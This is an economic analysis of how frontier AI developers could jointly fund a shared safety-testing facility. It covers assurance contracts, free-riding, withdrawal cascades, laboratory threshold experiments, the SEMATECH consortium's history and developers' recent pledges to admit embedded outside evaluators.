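The simplest way to address firms' fear of wasting money is to refund them if too few others pay. Each firm puts its $20 million into an account, and the operator receives the money only if the total reaches $100 million. A firm that pays gains $20 million if all the others pay and loses nothing if they don't, so paying never leaves it worse off than refusing.

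With a full refund, a firm that expects two others to refuse is equally well off whether it agrees to pay or refuses. Of the 32 possible combinations of choices, 27 are equilibria, and the facility opens in only one of them.

A small expense or inconvenience can therefore determine whether a developer signs. Tabarrok gives the example of having to walk to the town hall to sign up. If signing costs a developer $1 million in legal work and management time, it needs at least a 5 percent chance that all four others will sign, or about 47 percent confidence in each. That threshold is much easier to meet than 84 percent, but a sufficiently pessimistic firm will still stay away.

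The refund also has to be nearly complete. An operator that hires specialists before the last payment arrives will have spent part of the money by the time it learns of a shortfall. If a firm would lose $10 million of its $20 million, it has to be 76 percent confident that each of the others will pay, compared with 67 percent if it would lose $5 million.

### A bonus if the money falls short

Tabarrok's "dominant assurance contract" goes further by paying the signers if the project fails. A promoter offers the contract to *N* parties. If at least *K* of them accept, each of them pays *S* and the promoter supplies the good. If fewer than *K* accept, the promoter pays each of them a bonus, *F*.

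For the $100 million facility, let *K* be five, *S* $20 million and *F* $2 million. A firm that accepts gains $20 million if the other four accept and $2 million if any of them refuses. A firm that refuses gets nothing in either case. Accepting is now a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. This holds even if accepting costs $1 million, because the firm still gains $19 million or $1 million. Expecting failure no longer leads firms to refuse, since a firm that expects it can accept and collect the bonus.

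If all five firms understand this, they sign and the promoter never pays a bonus. Tabarrok compares the promise to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run without ever being used. But the firms must believe the promoter would pay, and if only one firm refused, the promoter would owe the other four $8 million. The companies and philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund committed more than $10 million at its launch, so donors could afford a guarantee of this size.

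A profit-seeking promoter could charge each firm almost $40 million and keep nearly the whole surplus. Tabarrok expects competition between promoters to bring the price down to cost, here $20 million per firm. Few promoters may be qualified to handle AI testing, so the firms would have reason to write the contract themselves or ask a non-profit to do it.

The contract is much weaker when the promoter doesn't know what the facility is worth to each firm. Suppose one of the five values it at only $15 million. That firm would lose $5 million if the contract succeeded, so it refuses to sign when it expects the others to. The other four collect $8 million in bonuses and no facility opens. In one of Tabarrok's examples, many people privately value a good anywhere between zero and a ceiling, with every value equally likely, and the promoter chooses the most profitable terms. The good then gets funded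 only about half the time, even though the calculation ignores production costs. The LessWrong essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly objects that promoters can rarely identify many people who value a good above some minimum. Five developers should be easier to identify than a large crowd, but a developer hoping for lower dues would still have a reason to understate its interest.

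### Why a refund doesn't stop free-riding

At the $80 million threshold, a refund protects a firm that pays when two or fewer others do. But it changes nothing for a firm that expects all four others to pay, which still gets $40 million by keeping its money and $20 million by paying.

With a refund and a threshold of $80 million, a firm pays if it thinks the other four are more likely to produce exactly three payments than four. If the others are equally reliable and act independently, this means each is less than 80 percent likely to pay. A firm that trusts them more than that does better to free-ride. If every firm pays with a probability of exactly 80 percent, none gains by changing its behaviour, and the facility opens 74 percent of the time. With a threshold of $100 million, by contrast, greater trust makes a firm more willing to pay.

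A bonus has a similar limit. It rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a lone signer would collect $2 million. But if the contract needs only four signatures, then in equilibrium four firms sign and the fifth benefits without paying.

The contract could require all five signatures even though four payments would be enough. Tabarrok's mayor does this when he announces that the dike will go ahead only if everyone in town agrees to help, and minimum participation clauses in treaties work similarly. But the requirement is no more believable than the threat to close the facility in the free-riding game, because if the fifth firm refused to sign, the other four would each gain $20 million by going ahead without it.

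The same problem can arise with the $100 million facility if dues are not fixed. If one of the five firms does not pay, the other four could cover the gap by paying $25 million each, and they would still gain unless the facility were worth less than that to each of them. The fifth firm's cooperation may still be irreplaceable if it has to supply something only it owns, such as access to its unreleased model.

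Excluding firms that don't pay from the benefits deals with free-riding more directly. At the $80 million threshold, the fifth firm has no reason to stay out if the operator can withhold at least half of the $40 million benefit from it. Tabarrok shows that accepting his contract is the best choice, however many signatures it requires, when the promoter can exclude non-payers completely.

### Threshold experiments

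Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks ran an experiment in 2000 that closely resembles the five-firm example. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) describes its design and results in a survey of earlier work. Groups of five played for 25 rounds, and each member had 55 tokens. If a group raised at least 125 tokens, an equal share of which was 25, every member received a reward of 30, 50 or 75 tokens, depending on the version. If it raised less, the experimenters refunded the contributions.

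The groups reached the threshold in 33 percent of rounds when the reward was 30 tokens, 59 percent when it was 50 and 63 percent when it was 75. There were four groups in each version. The middle reward is twice an equal share, just as the five firms' $40 million benefit is twice their dues. Other experiments with the same numbers, including one by Alberti and Cartwright, had success rates between 44 and 63 percent.

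That is a poor result for a game with a known threshold and a full refund. But the students could give any amount, and three of them had enough tokens to cover the whole cost. They could therefore try to free-ride, as a firm can at the $80 million threshold but not when all five firms' fixed payments are essential.

Alberti and Cartwright varied how much money the players had, in games with 120 students. In two versions, the group could succeed only if every member contributed, and groups reached the threshold in 65 and 71 percent of rounds. They reached it in 50 percent of rounds in the standard version, where others could make up for a missing contribution. The difference grew as players gained experience, with rates of 72 and 76 percent in the last five rounds, compared with 35 percent in the standard version. Groups also did better than in the standard version when members had plenty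 of money relative to what they needed to give. Each version had only four or five groups, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern fits the calculations above, because coordination was hardest when giving was costly and others could make up for a missing contribution.

Requiring agreement on individual shares may help too. In *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2011), every member of a group had to agree on what each would contribute. Groups succeeded more often, although they needed a few rounds to learn how to agree. A schedule of dues that all five firms sign would require the same kind of agreement.

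Evidence on refunds alone is mixed. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) found that a money-back guarantee encouraged funding in laboratory games. However, Alberti and Cartwright cite earlier results in which changes to refund and rebate rules affected how widely contributions varied but had little effect on how often groups succeeded. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) found that, in a game played only once, thresholds imposed by the experimenters were at best ineffective and often made things worse.

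Outside the laboratory, *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* tested refunds and publicly announced initial funding in a university's appeal to 3,000 households. A refund raised contributions, and increasing the initial funding from 10 to 67 percent of the goal raised them nearly sixfold. In the five-firm example, an outside grant of $40 million would reduce each firm's dues to $12 million and lower the confidence it needs in each of the others from 84 to 74 percent. But households may take a large initial gift as a sign that the cause is good, and AI developers are better placed to judge a testing facility for themselves.

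Early results for bonuses are encouraging. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found in an experiment that dominant assurance contracts increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok has since worked with both of them on further laboratory tests, and he writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work. He invented the mechanism, so tests by researchers with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

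### Does anyone know the threshold for adequate testing?

All these calculations assume that the firms know how much money is enough. Tabarrok limits his analysis to goods that naturally come in discrete units or whose efficient size people can work out. A lighthouse qualifies because engineers know where the rocks are and what the weather is like.

No one has published a comparable figure for AI testing. Some parts of a facility, such as a secure laboratory's isolated network and guards, have a minimum size that could be priced. But the range of dangers to test for has no obvious minimum, since another $5 million may always pay for another useful test. New models can also raise the amount needed before the next year's dues arrive.

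Uncertainty about the threshold can turn the assurance game back into the free-riding game. Suppose the firms think the threshold is equally likely to be $20 million, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million or $100 million. Each $20 million payment then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth $8 million to each firm. These payoffs are the same as in the linear game, where every firm does best by not paying.

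*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports an experiment in which groups could contribute to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Every member would lose money if the group's total fell below a threshold. When players knew the threshold, cooperation was usually strong enough to avoid the loss, and it remained strong when they were uncertain how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold lay.

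The firms do not need to know the exact figure. If the other four have paid, the fifth should pay as long as it thinks there is at least an even chance that the facility will fail without its $20 million. A detailed minimum budget could persuade it of that, but the operator has an interest in describing every expense as essential. Alberti and Cartwright remark that charities try to make every donation seem critical. Developers would have good reason to ask an independent engineer or accountant to check the figure.

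### From launch to renewal

A refund can get a facility opened, but it does not protect the third year's budget. By then the operator has spent the first two years' money, and each firm must again decide whether it trusts the others to pay. If five firms each have an independent 95 percent chance of renewing each year, the chance that all five renew twice is about 60 percent.

Each renewal therefore needs its own condition. The firms could pay the next year's dues into an account several months before the year begins, early enough for the operator to keep its specialists. The operator would receive the money only if the total reached the threshold. The firms could not safely drop this condition after one successful year. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, almost all the students had reached the highest effort level while effort was free, but they quickly fell back when it became risky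 again.

A refund offered at renewal covers only the new dues, not what the firms already spent on building the laboratory. Once the laboratory is built, it may also need fewer payers. Suppose $20 million of the first year's $100 million pays for construction, and the laboratory needs only $80 million a year after that. All five firms' payments were essential at launch, but now four are enough, so one firm can stop paying without closing the laboratory. A clause that closed it unless all five renewed would not help, because the other four would rather waive the clause than lose the laboratory.

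## How withdrawals start and spread

A firm that joins a pool voluntarily must decide at each renewal whether to stay. By then it knows how useful the tests are, how its own business is doing and how the other members have behaved. It may leave because it hopes to free-ride, because it doubts that the others will stay, or simply because membership is no longer worth the price.

### Paying now so that others pay later

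In the one-year free-riding game, each of the five firms does best by not paying. When the game repeats, the other four can respond. Suppose they stop paying for good once they see that one firm has stopped. A firm that keeps paying nets $20 million every year, while a firm that stops gets $32 million in the first year and nothing after that.

The better choice depends on *δ*, the value to the firm today of a dollar next year. Paying every year is worth 20 + 20*δ* + 20*δ*² + …, or 20/(1 − *δ*), which is at least 32 when *δ* is at least 0.375. A firm would therefore keep paying even if it valued next year's dollar at only 38 cents, and most companies value it far more highly.

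But the other members can't respond to a withdrawal until they notice it. They would see a missed payment within weeks, but they might take much longer to notice that a firm was sending its weaker engineers or handing over its models too late for proper testing. Suppose a firm withdraws in this way, saves as much as if it had stopped paying, and escapes notice for two years. It then collects $32 million in each of those years, and staying is better only if *δ* is at least 0.61. For a delay of *k* years the condition is *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.375, so a three-year delay requires 0.72. If the others find out within six months, 0.14 is enough.

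A firm also cares less about the pool's future if it may not be there to benefit. A developer could run out of money, sell itself to a rival or give up building frontier models. If the chance of this is *h* each year, next year's dollar is worth only *δ*(1 − *h*) to the firm today. With a *δ* of 0.9 and an *h* of 20 percent, that value is 0.72. The firm would still pay if the others needed two years to detect a withdrawal, but not quite if they needed three. If *h* is one in three, the value falls to 0.60, which is too low even for a two-year delay. A developer in financial trouble is therefore a less reliable member than others would expect from its payment record.

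A known closing date causes a similar problem. If everyone knows that the pool will end after five years, no firm has a reason to pay in the fifth, since its payment can't encourage others to pay in a sixth. If no one will pay in the fifth year, firms have no reason to pay in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Real firms may not reason that far back, but a government that announced a compulsory testing system for 2030 could still weaken a voluntary pool in 2029.

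### Would the others really stop?

These calculations assume that four firms would abandon the facility to punish the fifth. As in the one-year game, each of the four would still net $12 million a year by continuing, so the threat is weak. If the fifth firm is sure that the others will continue, it does better outside the facility every year, so it will leave no matter how much it cares about the future.

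Even an uncertain threat that the others will stop can keep the firm in. Suppose the firm thinks the others will notice its withdrawal after one year and then either stop for good, with probability *r*, or continue for good. Staying is then better if *δr* is at least 0.375. If *δ* is 0.9, a 42 percent chance that the others will stop is enough.

The four remaining members might stop contributing because they resent paying for a competitor, or because each doubts that the other three will continue. A member that wants to free-ride can therefore expect the tests to go on without it if the others trust each other, but leaving is riskier if they don't.

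If the four do continue, one of them would also gain by leaving. The exits should then stop, because a coalition of three is stable, so free-riding can shrink this pool without closing it.

### When each exit raises the others' dues

Withdrawals can spread much further when the facility's cost is fixed and the remaining members have to cover it. Suppose the operator shuts out every firm that doesn't pay, so none can free-ride. Five firms, A to E, value the facility at $70 million, $50 million, $38 million, $24 million and $18 million a year. The total is $200 million, as before, and they split the $100 million cost equally.

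| Yearly cost | Members | Share of each | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A, B, C, D, E | $20 million | E leaves, because it gains only $18 million |
| $100 million | A, B, C, D | $25 million | D leaves, because it gains only $24 million |
| $100 million | A, B, C | $33.3 million | All three stay |
| $115 million | A, B, C | $38.3 million | C leaves, because it gains only $38 million |
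| $115 million | A, B | $57.5 million | B leaves, because it gains only $50 million |
| $115 million | A | $115 million | A leaves and the facility closes |

The pool settles at three members, A, B and C, until costs rise by 15 percent. C then leaves because its equal share of the cost would exceed its benefit by about $300,000 a year. The facility closes, even though it was worth $158 million a year to the three firms and would have cost them $115 million. A and B could have kept it open by themselves, since it was worth $120 million a year to them, but A would have had to pay at least $65 million. The equal split causes the collapse, and dues in proportion to each firm's benefit would have kept all five firms in.

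Each of these firms leaves because its dues exceed what it gets in return, not because it wants to free-ride on the others. Shutting out non-payers can stop free-riding, but it does nothing to prevent this cascade of withdrawals.

Doubt about whether a partner will renew can start the cascade sooner. Suppose the cost is still $100 million, and C must commit to next year's dues before it knows whether B will renew. C gains $4.7 million if B stays and loses $12 million if B leaves, because C's share rises to $50 million. C therefore leaves if it thinks the chance of B leaving is above 28 percent. A rumour that B might leave could close a facility that all three would have continued to fund.

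The cascade is weaker if the facility costs less to run when it has fewer members. Suppose $50 million of the cost is fixed and each of the five members' tests adds $10 million. E still leaves, but the remaining four share $90 million, or $22.5 million each, and D stays because its benefit is $24 million. A cascade is therefore less likely if the operator can cancel computing contracts when a member leaves than if it has spent most of its budget on a building.

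### Events that change a firm's decision

A firm may also withdraw because its own testing has improved. If A builds a laboratory that does much of the same work, the shared facility might be worth only $30 million to it instead of $70 million. A would then leave the three-member pool rather than pay its $33.3 million share. B and C would face $50 million each, and the facility would close. The largest member may be the most likely to leave for this reason, since it has the most models to test and the most money to spend on testing them.

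A bad test result can also lead a developer to withdraw. The developer learns something useful when the facility finds a danger in its model, but it may lose customers if the finding leaks. C gains only $4.7 million a year from membership at a cost of $100 million. If C came to expect a 5 percent chance each year of a leak that would cost it $100 million, it would do better to leave and hire a private auditor.

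A company may also change its strategy or its leader. A new chief executive inherits dues that a predecessor agreed to pay, and may see the pool as that predecessor's project. Hassabis, for example, stopped running Google's AI efforts a month after he proposed a common testing body.

Joint funding can also break down because a rival never joins. If A had stayed out from the start, the facility would still have been worth $130 million a year to the other four. But an equal share would have been $25 million, which was too much for D and E. Once they left, B and C could not have continued on equal terms. The members would also have faced testing delays that A avoided.

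An outsider can also make joining less attractive. American companies planned a joint venture called U.S. Memories to reduce their dependence on Japanese memory chips. When it failed, some industry leaders partly blamed Japanese chip makers, which had cut prices and announced new factories, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Nobody offered firm evidence that the chip makers meant to sabotage the venture, but cheap chips would have weakened the case for it whatever the motive. A testing pool could similarly lose members if a government institute offered similar tests for free.

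### SEMATECH's early departures

SEMATECH is a well-documented case of rivals jointly funding technical work for many years. Fourteen US chip makers founded the research consortium in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. Its members wanted better and cheaper ways to make chips, which a company can profit from directly, so SEMATECH should have been easier to hold together than a joint fund for AI safety testing.

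The trade news site Tech Monitor reported at the time that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which planned the consortium, had hoped for 20 to 30 members, each paying 1 percent of its sales. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms that the 14 founders accepted. Each paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A firm with $50 million in sales paid 2 percent, while one with $3 billion paid half a percent. The US Defense Department contributed just under half of the yearly budget of about $200 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees, for six to 30 months each. Any firm could leave after giving two years' notice, so the others would learn of a withdrawal before the payments stopped.

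The SEMATECH consortium originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The money was for a fabrication plant where SEMATECH would develop and demonstrate manufacturing methods. In 1989, however, an internal study found that the members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. Fearing that these suppliers would not survive, SEMATECH began paying them to develop better machines. GAO put outside research at 48 percent of the 1991 budget, while the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that more than 60 percent was going to programmes with equipment makers.

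LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving the SEMATECH consortium, and Harris followed a year later, according to Irwin and Klenow. (Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, put all three departures in 1992.) All three companies complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes towards giving cash to equipment companies. AT&T's chip business reportedly gave notice in early 1994 that it might leave too.

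A departing company that hopes to free-ride has good reason to criticise the consortium's strategy instead of saying so. But Harris and LSI Logic had also told government auditors that their returns were lower than expected, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). Both had wanted help raising yields and cutting costs in their existing production. Of the other 11 companies that replied, six said they were at least breaking even, and two more, AT&T and Texas Instruments, had reached that point for the first time in 1991. The remaining three gave no overall answer, though one of them, Intel, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year, according to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite.

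The same consortium was therefore worth very different amounts to different members, as in the five-firm cascade. Flamm and Wang describe supporting evidence from a study by John Horrigan, which found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made chips and built them into their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on those of specialist chip makers.

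Free-riding may still have played a part. Members originally had a one-year exclusive right to buy equipment developed with SEMATECH's help. The consortium suspended this right in late 1991 because equipment makers needed to sell worldwide, and the first two departures came within months. Members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned GAO that the consortium would have a free-rider problem if it gave its members no specific advantage.

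Evidence on how much outsiders gained is mixed. When GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium, their companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, but many of the new machines were only just becoming available. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) acknowledged that non-members had benefited considerably, and Horrigan found some signs of this in share prices. The ten companies had mostly stayed out because they were small and could not afford the minimum dues, so they are poor examples of firms waiting to free-ride.

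SEMATECH required companies that joined late to pay dues for every year since its founding, which removed the advantage of waiting until the consortium had proved itself. GAO reported that by 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop this rule, but no serious applicant had come forward. Back dues that discourage firms from waiting at the start can also deter them from joining later.

The three departures did not set off a cascade, partly because each member's dues depended on its own sales and did not rise when another firm left. Departures could still have reduced the federal contribution, which could not exceed half of the total. By the end of 1991, the members' cumulative contributions exceeded the government's by only $4.6 million, so losing a dollar of dues could soon have cost the consortium a dollar of federal money as well.

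According to GAO, SEMATECH officials proposed that the government continue its support until one of the largest members left because it was no longer benefiting enough. Under that rule, one large member's departure could have ended federal funding for everyone.

### Whether members saved money by sharing

Leaving is more expensive for a firm if it then has to do the shared work itself. Irwin and Klenow looked at the total research spending of SEMATECH's members to see whether they were in this position. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, firms join to pay for research that also benefits others and that each would otherwise neglect, so their total spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, they join to avoid duplicating research, so their spending falls.

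In their model, a firm's effective research is

*RE* = *RI* + (1 + *λ*)*θRS*,

where *RI* is the firm's own research spending and *RS* is the total that members pay into the consortium. The government adds *λ* dollars for each of the members' dollars, and *θ* measures how useful a dollar of the consortium's research is to the firm. If the members pay $100 million and the government matches it, membership replaces 200*θ* million dollars of a firm's own research. A firm that pays $5 million in dues therefore gains if *θ* is above 0.025. Without the government's money, *θ* would have to be above 0.05. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the firms that left may have had low values of *θ*.

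Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 US companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members, allowing for each firm's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes from year to year. In most of their estimates, membership lowered the share by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH, or about 9 percent of the whole sample's research spending. They concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted better.

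Flamm and Wang later obtained some of the original data behind this result but could not reproduce many of the published numbers. They reproduced one estimate of the fall, 1.5 percentage points, but found that another, printed as about 1 point, should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang corrected the sample and extended it to 1998, most estimates that gave larger firms more weight still showed a fall, but with wide margins of error. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' spending somewhat. The $300 million figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

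Flamm and Wang also questioned how much can be inferred about companies' motives from a fall in spending. Shared research may make a company's own projects more profitable, leading it to spend more even if it joined only to save money. And companies that commit to joint research with modest benefits for others may spend less.

If a joint AI testing facility runs biological tests that every developer would otherwise run for itself, a firm that leaves has to pay for its own laboratory and specialists. If the facility looks only for large-scale harms that no developer would study alone, a firm can leave without replacing anything. A facility could do both, which would make it easier to keep the members who fund the work on large-scale harms.

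### After the federal money ended

In 1992, GAO asked SEMATECH's 12 remaining members whether they would pay more if the government cut its contribution from $100 million to $80 million. Ten said they would not. Making up the difference would have cost them less than $2 million each on average, but Texas Instruments and AT&T said the money would have to come out of their own research projects.

Two years later, the board voted to continue without federal money, and the last appropriation came in fiscal year 1996. By then the government had contributed $848 million and the members $863 million, according to SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang report that the members then paid more than they had during the subsidy. The members may have changed their minds because the US industry had recovered. But members that hope to keep a subsidy also have good reason to say they won't replace it, so AI developers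 may likewise understate what they would pay for testing.

SEMATECH's survival supports the sharing hypothesis without relying on disputed statistics. Irwin and Klenow had argued that, if firms joined mainly to fund research that benefited others, the consortium could not exist without the subsidy and the members' exclusive right to new equipment. It continued after losing both, although members kept some advantages, including earlier access to equipment. In 1996 the board adopted a new mission of creating "shared competitive advantage" for them.

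New disagreements followed when SEMATECH admitted foreign companies. Semiconductor Digest reported that it set up International SEMATECH in 1998 with Hyundai, Philips, Siemens and two other foreign chip makers, but that Samsung and LG declined to join. Later that year, Motorola gave two years' notice that it would leave unless the research moved closer to its own interests, according to Tech Monitor. Motorola was paying $20 million a year, about a seventh of a budget that had fallen to around $140 million, so the other members had reason to listen. Conexant and Lucent had also expressed doubts, but SEMATECH had persuaded them to stay. National Semiconductor had left the year before, and Compaq was expected to leave.

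Notice periods thus gave SEMATECH time to negotiate, but they also gave large members a way to demand changes. Moving the consortium's research towards Motorola's interests could make membership less useful to another member, as the earlier move towards equipment suppliers had done for LSI Logic and Harris. Tech Monitor also noted that members were finding it harder to agree on research that didn't touch their commercial secrets, because the Japanese threat that had united them had faded. A testing pool that developers founded after a serious AI accident could lose support in the same way if several years passed without another.

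Some members later wanted only part of what SEMATECH offered. Micron returned in 2007, 15 years after leaving, but joined only the manufacturing programme, whose goals it called "better aligned for our business needs" (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). A notice in the Federal Register (2015) listed ten more companies that had withdrawn, including Qualcomm, Renesas and United Microelectronics, but gave no reasons.

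The industry blog SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* discussed an unconfirmed claim that Intel, which it called the consortium's leading financial supporter, had left too. It suggested that the industry now had three or four giants that could each spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project and so had less reason to pool their money. Frontier AI developers are also few and well funded, so a shared testing fund could face this problem from its first year.

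## Which model fits the conduct of AI developers

If one member of a funding pool promises to keep paying, a firm that doubts its partners should become more willing to contribute, and a firm that hopes to free-ride should become less willing. Frontier developers have publicly made, copied and dropped several safety commitments, which is some evidence of how they would behave in such a pool.

### What each explanation predicts

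Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for when a company should cooperate. The company gets *a* if it and its rival both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates, and *d* if neither does. If the chance that the rival will cooperate is *p*, cooperating is worthwhile when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

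Suppose three of a firm's four rivals are certain to pay and the fourth may not. If the facility's threshold is $100 million, the payoffs in millions of dollars are *a* = 20, *b* = −20 and *c* = *d* = 0, so the firm should pay when *p* is above one half. If the threshold is $80 million, the payoffs are *a* = *b* = 20, *c* = 40 and *d* = 0, so the firm should pay only when *p* is below one half.

A reliable promise from the last rival therefore leads the firm to join at the higher threshold and stay out at the lower one. Askell and colleagues mention the second possibility in footnotes, warning that more trust can weaken the incentive to cooperate in "anti-coordination" games. In the one-year linear game, a promise changes nothing unless the remaining members would close a facility that had become too small. In that case, a promise to keep it open would again make leaving safer.

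A third explanation is that firms pay for self-regulation to forestall a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of corporate environmental policy. Consumers who want a law against pollution must pay to organise a political campaign, and firms can voluntarily cut pollution by just enough that the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The economists also studied toxic chemical releases in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases.

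The same reasoning predicts that firms will lose interest when the threat fades. Suppose a law on compulsory testing would cost each of the five firms $200 million a year, and the pool lowers the chance of such a law by 15 percentage points. That reduction alone is worth $30 million a year to each firm. If legislators turn to other matters and the pool lowers the chance by only five points, the reduction is worth $10 million a year, which is less than the dues. All five firms would then want to close the pool, even if they trusted each other completely.

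Preventing a law is a public good for the industry, since a firm that pays nothing escapes the law too. If each firm's payment lowers the chance of a law by three percentage points, a firm gets back $6 million in expected savings for its $20 million and would rather free-ride. If a single refusal would bring the law, the firms are in an assurance game, where each wants to pay only if it expects the others to pay. The wish to avoid a law can therefore explain why firms value a pool, but a particular firm may still not pay because it wants to free-ride or doubts that the others will pay.

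The table shows how a remaining member would probably respond to four events, depending on its main motive.

| Event | Hopes to free-ride | Doubts the others | Wants to forestall a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival signs a binding promise to pay for five years | More likely to leave | More likely to stay | Little change |
| A large member leaves | More likely to stay, if its own payment is now essential | More likely to leave | Little change, unless the exit alarms legislators |
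| Legislators give up on compulsory testing | Little change | Little change | More likely to leave |
| The operator shuts out firms that don't pay | More likely to stay | Little change | Little change |

A departing firm's stated reasons are weaker evidence than any of these responses, because a free-rider has good reason to hide its motive.

### People who give if others give

In most public-goods experiments, researchers see only what participants gave and have to guess why. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr addressed this problem in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). Participants were in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens. Every token put into the common project returned 0.4 to each member, the same return as in the five-firm example. Each participant chose a contribution and filled in a table of what they would give for every possible average contribution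 by the other three. The table determined the payment for one randomly chosen member of each group, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

Half of the 44 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent were free-riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave. Another 14 percent raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, and then lowered them. Participants played the game only once, so nobody could have been giving to build a reputation.

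Both explanations can therefore be right about different members of the same group. If firms resembled these participants, a funding pool of five firms would have about a one in six chance (0.7⁵) of containing no free-rider. A single free-rider could drive down the contributions of members who would otherwise have paid. The conditional cooperators also tended to give slightly less than the others' average, so contributions could decline even in a group with no free-riders.

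These percentages come from students playing with 20 tokens and can't be applied to five developers, partly because a company's board may refuse a payment that its chief executive wants to make. The experiment is more useful as a reason to avoid rules that assume every member has the same motive.

### Turning a dilemma into an assurance problem

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI in 2019, applied similar reasoning to responsible AI development as a whole. They argued that a company racing its rivals may spend less on safety than it would like, because caution would slow it down. If every company does this, they finish in much the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

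Their remedy is to change the companies' payoffs and beliefs until each prefers to cooperate when it expects the others to. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from mutual cooperation and lose more when nobody cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting the others. Laws, liability and customers' preferences can change the payoffs in these ways.

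In the linear game, withholding benefits from firms that don't pay can give a firm reason to pay. If the other four firms either all pay in full or all pay nothing, a firm that pays nets $20 million when they pay and loses $12 million when they don't. If the operator withholds half the benefit from non-payers, a firm that refuses while the others pay gets $16 million instead of $32 million. Paying is then the better choice if the firm thinks the others are more than 75 percent likely to pay. If the operator withholds the whole benefit, that threshold falls to 37.5 percent.

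A firm that doubts the others enough will still refuse to cooperate. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that fully solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone who can't tell which game the firms are playing would therefore be wise to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma and add whatever reassurance the firms still need.

The argument is theoretical, and Askell and colleagues list its simplifications. In practice, companies can cooperate to different degrees, can fail to cooperate unintentionally, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. All three problems arose when developers began making promises about outside evaluators.

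### The promises to admit outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to giving a team of "embedded" outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals to agree, but Amodei called on governments to make them match it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that Amodei was right but proposed no policy of his own.

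Altman's response fits the assurance model, since one firm committed itself and a competitor followed. It fits free-riding less well, because a free-riding OpenAI would have let Anthropic bear the cost alone. But OpenAI had little to gain by free-riding, since Anthropic's evaluators would examine Anthropic's models and OpenAI would benefit only through published methods and greater public confidence in the industry.

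Competition for staff could also explain why OpenAI followed. In November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few did so, he wrote, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. A company that copies a rival for this reason gets a private benefit and doesn't need to trust the rival.

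On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that evaluate or study AI models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models.

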